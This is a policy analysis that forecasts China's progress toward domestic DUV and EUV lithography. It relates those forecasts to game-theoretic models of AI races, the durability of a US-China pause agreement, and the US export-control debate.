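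The earliest EUV forecasts are also for a modest milestone. In August 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) was November 2027, and by June 2026 it had moved to May 2027. But a single working prototype might be enough to settle that question. Patel expects China to have working EUV tools by 2030, but only a few, because ASML took another five to seven years to go from a working tool to mass production. If China took as long, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, slightly before the AI Futures Project's earliest date.

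Forecasters disagree mainly about EUV in volume production. In June 2026, the 51 people who had answered Metaculus' question *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* gave an 87% chance of this happening before 2033. They might be counting on ASML's machines as well as Chinese ones, since the question does not specify who makes the machine. But Metaculus forecasters also gave a 90% chance that a Chinese company would market an EUV machine by 2033, up from 80% in late 2025, so imports can't explain much of their confidence.

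Industry specialists are far more pessimistic. Ahn Jin-ho, the Korean EUV researcher, considers a one-off demonstration possible but a high-volume machine unlikely "within the next decade", which would mean not before 2036. The Star reported his view under a weaker headline, *China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, which covers only the years up to 2030. Jo found similar doubts among experts in October, when the start-up Langdao was promising a commercial light source within three to five years. Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's chip business, called 15 years a reasonable estimate for a Chinese EUV machine, which would mean about 2041, but he added that China's progress is hard to measure (권, 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"*).

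ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave a lag instead of a date. He said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV leaves China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, as 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports. ASML's chief executive had given the same range in 2024, but a range five years wide would hide two years of progress. To turn a lag into a date, one has to assume a speed. If China is L years behind and covers s years of ASML's history in each calendar year, then

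time to reach ASML's present level = L / s
time to draw level with ASML = L / (s − 1).

If China is 12.5 years behind ASML and advances 1.5 times as fast, it would reach ASML's present level in about 8 years but take 25 years to catch up, because ASML would keep advancing too. If China advances only as fast as ASML, it would reach ASML's present level in 12.5 years, around 2039, and never catch up.

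Zeiss and ASML know the machine better than any other forecaster, but they also have an interest in long estimates, because further sales to China look harmless if a Chinese rival is 15 years away. Rohmund and Fouquet also warn that tighter controls could speed up Chinese research. Metaculus forecasters have no such interest, but most of them probably know less about mirrors and overlay, and they lose little if they are wrong about 2033.

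Crowd forecasts on this subject have a short and mixed record. In late 2024, forecasters on a platform run by the think tank RAND gave a 45% chance that a Chinese organization would produce an EUV machine able to expose at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). With three years left and no Chinese EUV machine known to have made a working chip, 45% now looks much too high. The same platform's forecasters did better on immersion DUV. In November 2024 they gave a 25% chance that China would have a machine capable of 140 wafers an hour before 2026, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024), and no such machine had publicly appeared by the deadline. RAND also put the questions to a workshop of experts, who were slightly more accurate than the crowd,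 according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), but that comparison rests on a single event because only the DUV deadline had passed.

The specialists' dates for EUV in volume production are more credible than the Metaculus crowd's. To meet the crowd's date, China would have to go from its 2025 prototype to volume production in under eight years. ASML, with better suppliers and customers, needed at least 11 years to go from demonstration tools to first commercial use. A state that ignores cost might well run a few poor EUV machines in a factory before 2033, and a lenient judge might count that as volume production.

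### A second base rate from other industries

China's record in other industries gives an estimate that does not depend on ASML. The table converts the milestone dates into years since each state effort began and adds two foreign precedents.

| Effort | Start | First volume production | Frontier parity | Equipment independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 2001 | 1 year | 6 years; about 17 for the best cells | about 19 years |
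| Batteries | 2001 | already begun | about 19 years | about 17 years |
| LCD | early 2000s | about 3 years | about 15 years | not after 20 |
| OLED | about 2012 | about 2 years | close after 14 | not after 14 |
| NAND | 2016 | 3 years | close after 6 | not after 10 |
| DRAM | 2016 | 3 years | not after 10 | not after 10 |
| C919 airliner | 2008 | 14 years | not after 18 | not after 18 |
| CJ-1000A engine | 2011 | at least 19 years | not reached | not reached |
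| Japanese lithography | 1976 | 4 years | about 9 years | – |
| Samsung's DRAM | 1983 | 1 year | about 9 years | – |

For the airliner, the first delivery stands in for volume production.

China usually began volume production within about three years but took much longer to replace the foreign machines it used. A lithography scanner is one of those machines, so the time taken to replace them is the best comparison. Only the solar and battery industries have done so, after 17 to 19 years. The four display and memory efforts are still unfinished, so an average of the two finished cases would leave out the industries that take longest. It is therefore safer to treat 17 to 19 years as the fast end of the range.

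If Chinese EUV takes 17 to 19 years, it would arrive between 2032 and 2034 counting from 2015, or between 2038 and 2040 counting from 2021. Taken together, these dates are earlier than the range of 2037 to 2044 from ASML's history, but the unfinished cases suggest adding some years, and EUV is harder than anything in a solar factory. Based on both base rates, the late 2030s are a reasonable central estimate.

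The record is less useful for forecasting immersion DUV. Counting from SMEE's founding gives 2019 to 2021, which China has already missed. Counting from Yuliangsheng's founding in 2022 gives 2039 to 2041, but that leaves out twenty years of earlier work. The Japanese precedent of nine years gives an earlier date, 2031 if counted from 2022, but Nikon started much closer to the leader.

### Slow, middle and fast cases

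Three cases show what these estimates could mean for computing power. They start from the product method's midpoints of 9.5 years for DUV and 13 for EUV, and divide them by China's speed relative to ASML:

date = 2025 + ASML's interval / relative speed.

In the middle case, China's advantages and handicaps cancel out, so the relative speed is 1. The fast case uses 1.5. The embargo study's 49% rise in research would produce about that speed if progress rose in proportion to spending, and so would AI in the example above. In the slow case, a few parts, most likely the optics, delay everything else, and the relative speed is 0.7.

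| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-capable DUV in large-scale use | 2039 | 2035 | 2031 |
| 5 nm EUV in large-scale use | 2044 | 2038 | 2034 |
| Fleet of 200 advanced DUV machines | 2045 | 2039 | 2033 |
| China's share of new AI computing power in 2040 | about 4% | about 11% | about 29% |

A fleet of 200 would add almost 30% to the capacity of the 343 DUV machines that China now relies on for advanced chips, if each new machine did half the work of one of ASML's. The fast case assumes 100 machines a year, Patel's guess for 2030. The middle case assumes 50 a year and the slow case about 33.

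The shares of computing power are much rougher than the dates. They cover only chips made in China and come from

r = (China's AI wafers / everyone else's) × (computing power per Chinese wafer / per foreign wafer), with a share of r / (1 + r).

In the slow case, China processes a quarter as many AI wafers as the rest of the world, mostly on ageing ASML scanners, and gets 15% as much computing power from each. In the middle case, it processes half as many wafers and gets 25% as much computing power from each. In the fast case, it processes an equal number and gets 40%. All six inputs are assumptions, and they depend on China solving its shortage of high-bandwidth memory by 2040. Even the slow case could be too high if Washington stops ASML's machines in China from being serviced.

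The first Chinese EUV machines would add little capacity compared with the rest of the world's machines. Patel estimates in 2ooks' *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) that a gigawatt of AI chips needs about 3.5 of ASML's EUV machines. If that means a gigawatt of chips a year, 35 Chinese machines at half ASML's productivity could supply about 5 gigawatts a year, more than double the roughly 2 gigawatts that OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. But 凤凰网 reports that ASML expects to deliver about 65 EUV machines this year and more than 80 next year, and Patel expects about 100 in 2030. At 100 machines a year, ASML's customers would increase their annual production capacity by almost 30 gigawatts of chips each year.

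The middle case is the most likely. The fast case seems more likely than the slow one, mainly because AI research tools are improving quickly and Chinese toolmakers now have factories to test in. But Chinese scanners don't make 7 nm chips at scale before 2031 in any of the cases. Until then, they can help mainly by making older chips and the coarser layers of advanced ones, which would free some of ASML's machines for the finest layers.

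## Formal models of how a rival's catch-up speed affects safety

A formal model of a race specifies the players, their choices and their goals. Solving it means finding an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Such models can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they are useful for checking intuitions. In these models, a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one only under certain conditions, though people often assume it always is.

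### Why a close race can lower safety

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

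Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as

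s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the other team to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With an enmity of 0.5, the AI is safe with a probability of 80% if the lead is 0.4, but only 20% if the lead is 0.1. Reducing the enmity to 0.2 while the lead stays at 0.1 raises the probability to 50%.

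Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both know both. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk instead falls from 56% when each team knows only its own capability to 42% when both know both. Teams that learn they are far apart in capability stop competing, and this happens more often when enmity is low.

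### Luck and desperate followers

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is 55% if m is 1 and 88% if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then buys a large gain in the chance of winning. When Emery-Xu and colleagues compare public knowledge of capabilities with private knowledge, public knowledge is safer except in very decisive races. The warning about too much information therefore depends partly on the assumption that luck plays no role.

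A follower that catches up can even reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile follower cuts corners on safety because it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this from people playing a simplified race. If China is that kind of follower, chip controls that keep it slightly behind could be more dangerous than a tie.

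The leader can also try to persuade the follower to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Whether the bargain holds depends on how far behind the follower is, and a follower that has almost caught up has less reason to accept.

### Cheaper compute

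Chips enter explicitly in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each player buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance grows with compute to the power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with safety compute to the power α, but they fall with performance to the power θ, which measures how much harder a more capable AI is to make safe. If a player doubles its spending on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

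2^(α − θβ).

With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by 29% if θ is 2 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. More expensive compute therefore makes a race between identical players safer only if θ exceeds α/β.

Chinese progress in chipmaking would mainly make compute cheaper for the follower. The nearest case in the model is a subsidy for the less productive of two players. If θ is high, the subsidy lowers safety because it brings the players closer together. If θ is low, it does less harm than the same subsidy to the more productive player, and may improve safety, because the less productive player no longer has to cut corners to keep up. Nobody seems to have measured θ for frontier AI, so we cannot use the model to determine which case applies.

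Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one player makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without losing the race. A smaller subsidy can make things worse. The result assumes that players want performance only to win, which leaves out most commercial and military uses of AI. They checked their findings by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove them in general.

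### When rivals slow down together

Players in these models can cut corners on safety, but they can't agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed continuously, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

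A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the risk of racing:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep pace with the threshold, and either behaviour sustains itself.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing no longer sustains itself, but keeping pace does.

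With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can restrain themselves at much lower levels of risk. Between the two limits, both firms would rather slow down, but a firm that slows alone gets a lower payoff than if it had kept racing (1.5% lower in one example).

Catching up is harmless when the firms restrain themselves. The leader waits at the threshold while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep pace with safety. The leader accepts this because losing its lead costs it only some profit. Governments may care far more about a lead. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes everything, and a disaster harms each player equally, whether that player waits or deploys. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the decision, and everyone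 races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a case between these extremes. The leader and the follower have different limits at which pausing becomes worthwhile, so the leader may be willing to pause while the follower still gains from racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a rival's progress becomes visible only after six months, a firm can race unseen for that long. With g = 0.5, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar effect in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can only stop permanently. If these firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, endless racing is self-sustaining. Information helps here because the firms can respond to it, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once.

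### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model gives both firms the same top speed, so it cannot represent a follower slowed by a chip shortage. Gan (2026) models such a follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* and measures its catch-up time in months.

The follower's own research, which needs chips, adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. The follower also learns from the leader's ideas, publications, models or leaks, and this diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining capability gap, G, each month. The follower's speed is therefore a + δG.

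Suppose that the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −a − δG.

After t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ,

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The follower draws level when G(t) = 0. Solving for t gives the catch-up time T:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader halts.

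For example, let the gap be 1, and let own research add 0.034 a month and diffusion close 13.3% of the remaining gap. Then u is 0.133/0.034, or about 3.9, and

T = ln(4.9) / 0.133 ≈ 12 months.

After the leader halts, the follower takes twelve months to close the gap. Its initial speed of 0.167 a month would close the gap in six months, but it slows down as there is less left to copy. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

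Gan's main calibration also lets research speed up, because compute doubles every six months and better models make researchers more productive. It assumes that a follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to reach a halted leader. Both inputs are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, which put the lead at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. The model calculates from these two inputs that 81% of the follower's progress must come from diffusion at the start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same estimates to set a limit on how long a leader can delay.

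A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up much faster. Even without diffusion, it would need only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress.

### Chips and diffusion

Chips still matter even if diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress just after the leader halts. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs its own research to catch up fully. In the simple example, a follower without its own research would never catch up, while one without diffusion would need 29 months.

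Reducing either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% lengthens the example's catch-up time by about 0.6 months. Chip controls would have to cut compute by 19% to slow research by 10%, because Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. In the full model, slowing the follower's research by 25% adds 1.5 months and requires a 44% cut in compute, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost, or whether it is possible.

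The table shows what happens if the follower does more of its own research. Each follower starts six months behind. I added the second column, which gives the compute the follower would need if it used its chips as well as the leader does.

| Own research speed, relative to leader | Compute, relative to leader | Diffusion's share of initial progress | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
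| 0.27 | about 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | about 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 50% | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 4.4 months |

China probably has more than 1.7% of America's compute. Chips from Chinese designers supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and Chinese developers rent more abroad. On compute alone, the second row may fit China better than the first, though weaker software could justify a lower figure. In the middle case for Chinese lithography, China has 11% of new AI computing power in 2040, which would put it between the second and third rows.

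The model also unrealistically assumes that the follower can absorb the leader's discoveries without any compute. In practice, a laboratory needs chips to use a new training method or run a stolen model. A chip shortage therefore probably slows diffusion too, so the 81% figure likely overstates the share of the follower's progress that chip controls cannot affect.

Limiting diffusion has a drawback too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three competing laboratories that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. If each published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the 69-month pace without a rule. But publication would also help foreign rivals, so the openness that slows a domestic race could shorten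 the country's lead.

### When the leader slows down alone

A domestic safety rule can raise global risk when a follower is racing to catch up. In Gan's calibration, a cap on the monthly risk from the leader's AI lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same level with less safety research behind it.

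A 12-month pause at the beginning works much better if the leader spends it on safety research, in which case it lowers the global risk from 80% to 29%. But these figures assume that the first country to reach the final level of capability ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI defensively. If the follower continues anyway, the risk is 99% without a pause and 94% with one.

### Why a pause agreement becomes harder to sustain

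If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but each may be tempted to continue in secret. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and succeeds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

Monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The other country has a response window of w months, after which a finding comes too late. For a cheating follower, Gan sets this window equal to its catch-up time, less any delay in restarting the leader's programme. The cheater goes undetected for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). If caught, it ends up in an open race and gets 1.0. It therefore prefers to comply if

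e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means m ≥ 0.383 / w.

With a window of 12 months, the agreement needs 0.032 findings a month. With a window of 4.4 months, it needs 0.087, about 2.7 times as many. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause and loses 27 × m to monitoring, where m is the number of findings a month, so it will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 6.9 months, and a follower with the leader's compute is too fast for that.

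The window also shrinks while both countries comply, because both keep adding chips even though neither improves its AI. A secret programme that starts later can therefore close the same gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | yes |
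| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | no |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from the pause. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement, would need to last five years.

The agreement can hold until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it cannot start if monitoring costs twice as much. It can last only until month 10.9 if restarting the leader's programme is delayed by two months, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5.

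The growth of China's chip supply thus matters even during a pause that both sides respect. If an agreement also kept the follower's compute from growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are invented. In this model, "deterrence" means only that cheating is unprofitable on average. At the start of the pause, the monitoring required for this would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. A government that fears losing control of its future would probably want much better odds. Raising the chance to 90% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what the countries are willing to pay for.

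The agreement game also treats a race as much less dangerous than the rest of the model does. It assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause, while the full simulation gives 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. With the simulation's figures, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable at month 6.1. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

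The figure of month 18.9 also depends on what counts as a decisive lead. Gan assumes the follower gains its advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower moves ahead during the pause and the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. Passing the leader is decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary advantage, such as disabling the leader's data centres. If only the final level matters, this follower has little to gain from cheating.

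If two countries have equal AI and equal compute, either could take the lead immediately by cheating, so how long an agreement can hold depends on how large a lead is decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can start. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. The main example avoids this problem for the leader by fixing the follower's response time at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement again fails at month 12.4.

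The direction of the result is more robust than any of the dates. In every case that starts with some time to respond, that time shrinks as compute grows. Doubling the time that full-speed development takes moves the main date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. But the model leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and governments that change their chip investment in response to the agreement. False alarms would make a pause harder to sustain, while the prospect of renewing the agreement could make it easier.

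## Arguments about what slow and fast catch-up would do to a US-China race

Applying a formal model to the US-China race requires assumptions about the size of the lead, when AI becomes decisive, and what a government would do with extra time. People disagree about all three, and much of the dispute over export controls comes from those disagreements.

### The American lead in 2026

American models are probably about half a year ahead of Chinese ones. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months, which is a judgement but falls within the same range. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so the true gap could differ if either side has a better model it hasn't released.

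The American lead looks smaller in test scores. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Stanford data in which the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those data end in early 2025, and it is hard to work out from them how many months behind the Chinese systems are. If two models both score near the maximum on a test, the gap will be small however long the weaker one took to get there.

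In computing power the lead is far larger, since Chinese designers' chips supply only about 5% as much as Nvidia's. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a 20-fold disadvantage corresponds to a delay of

6 × log₂(20) ≈ 26 months.

Chinese models are far less than 26 months behind, so their developers must make up most of the difference in other ways. They rent foreign chips and learn from American work. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals are closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic competes with these companies, which gives it a commercial reason to complain, but a lag so much shorter than 26 months suggests that something of the kind is happening.

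### Plan A and the dates

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for a US-China agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a year-by-year scenario and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives in 2040 with an agreement, rather than in 2030 without one.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario its writer contributed to, in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts and, before restarting in 2040, use AI systems of that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

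The three cases for Chinese lithography fit this calendar very differently:

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-capable DUV in large-scale use | 2039, late in the pause | 2035, as the pause begins | 2031, two years after the agreement |
| Fleet of 200 advanced DUV machines | 2045, after the restart | 2039, late in the pause | 2033, before the pause |
| 5 nm EUV in large-scale use | 2044, after the restart | 2038, during the pause | 2034, before the pause |

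If superintelligence arrives in 2030, these machines will come too late to matter. China would have to rely on the ASML scanners it already owns, its small supply of HBM, and foreign chips that it can buy, smuggle or rent. That might not be enough for even one leading model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors and cites estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese memory in 2028, according to Epoch AI's figures.

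EUV machines would matter again in a long pause. In the middle case, China would sign the agreement while it still depended on ASML, but would have its own EUV machines before the pause ended. That dependence may have helped bring about the agreement, which would then have to hold without it.

### Time for safety work

If China catches up slowly, American developers can stop to fix a problem and still be ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants them to use some of that lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

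In Gan's simple example, a leader that halted completely would lose about 29% of its lead in two months and 41% in three. Amodei's wait should reduce the lead by less because other research could continue, but developers would have to repeat it for each much stronger model.

Suppose that a Chinese follower starts six months behind and has the computing power that each case gives China in 2040. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests it would need about ten and a half months to reach a halted leader in the slow case, eight in the middle case and six and a half in the fast case. The slow case gives the leader only about four more months than the fast one, enough for one or two of Amodei's waits. A shortage of chips might also have left the follower further behind at the start, which would make the difference larger.

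But nothing requires American companies to use a lead to work on safety. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to Gan, each company promises four layers of control: monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and it includes no Chinese company or government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

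In Gan's model of three competing companies, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to 4%. Those probabilities depend on invented inputs, but the comparison supports Amodei's view that companies need a rule on pace. Without such a rule, competition may keep them from using the time that slow Chinese catch-up gives them.

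### A rival believed to be close

Governments act on their beliefs about a rival, and those beliefs can be wrong for years. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025 the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters warned that without it the US would lose the race to China. American models were ahead at the time, so a lead of some months evidently doesn't remove the pressure to give up safety rules.

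Abiri argues that if leads disappear within months, a country that drops its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. This is convincing while AI improves steadily, but less so if AI starts to speed up its own development. In Gan's calibration, half of the progress in the final 18 months comes in the last three. A developer six months ahead could then finish before its rival was halfway, unless the rival learned a lot from it. In that case, a short lead could be decisive, but a mistake made in a hurry would also do the most damage.

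In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better AI model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. One possible answer comes from Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a capable and very hostile follower takes more risks when it is behind.

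China's secrecy about lithography makes misjudgements likely. A laboratory prototype can alarm Washington a decade before it affects the supply of chips, while real progress at a company like Aishengna may stay hidden until its machines are in factories. In the fast case, American officials might not recognize the change until after 2031.

Slower Chinese progress would not end the race among American companies either. Gan's three laboratories race each other without any foreign competitor. But if China were far behind, opponents of regulation would lose one of their best arguments, and that might make it possible to set a common limit on how fast companies develop AI.

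### The dispute over export controls

Supporters of tighter controls start from America's lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's work on national security policy, told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools are the most important factor in China's catch-up that the United States can control. Anthropic argues in a policy essay that the main task for America and its allies is to avoid squandering their advantage. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Washington has not fully used China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment. The gaps it lists include legal purchases of advanced AI chips, remote access through cloud services, and the servicing of restricted machines after sale.

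Nvidia has long argued that export controls create its Chinese competitors. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had given Chinese companies more determination and more government support. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so its view is at least as self-interested as Anthropic's. According to an article in American Affairs, Chinese factories would have remained reluctant to use inferior domestic equipment without the controls.

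The history of YMTC supports Nvidia's claim, and so do the studies that found more patenting by Chinese suppliers of controlled goods. The controls helped start China's shift to domestic suppliers, but lifting them now would probably not restore the old dependence, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to continue the shift. Beijing has kept some 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, and it reportedly requires chipmakers that expand to buy half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

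How much Nvidia's argument matters also depends on how long one expects the race to last. If controls alone account for the difference between the middle and fast cases, they would bring domestic 7 nm scanners forward from 2035 to 2031 and raise China's share of new AI computing power in 2040 from 11% to 29%. That would be a major drawback of the controls if the race lasts until 2040, but would hardly matter if it ends by 2030.

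The harm has to be measured against a world without controls, so even the larger share isn't a fair measure of it. In that world, Chinese factories could have been buying EUV machines since 2019, and China might have more computing power than in any of the three cases. Nvidia's argument is stronger for selling China somewhat outdated chips than for selling it the machines that make them.

### What export controls can buy

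Washington could also offer to relax controls in exchange for an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get mutual limits. This differs from using controls to preserve a lead, because Washington would have to give up some of its advantage when China agreed.

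The more AI chips China makes itself, the less the offer is worth to it. If the United States and its allies offered chips equal to a tenth of everyone else's new AI computing power in 2040, they would add 267% to China's own output in the slow case, 80% in the middle case and 25% in the fast case. In 2026, adding a tenth of Nvidia's output to China's domestic supply of new computing power would roughly triple it. Controls are therefore worth most in negotiations held soon. In all three cases, Plan A's date of 2029 comes before Chinese scanners make 7 nm chips at scale.

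The best evidence against this plan is that Beijing has held back the H200s in Hong Kong even though its own developers badly want them. It may therefore not concede much for permission to buy more. Chipmaking machines would probably give Washington more leverage, because Chinese factories can't yet do without ASML's scanners or the engineers who service them. But threatening to restrict them will persuade Beijing only if it believes that complying will end the threat. If Congress writes the restrictions into law, as the MATCH Act would, a president may find them hard to trade away.

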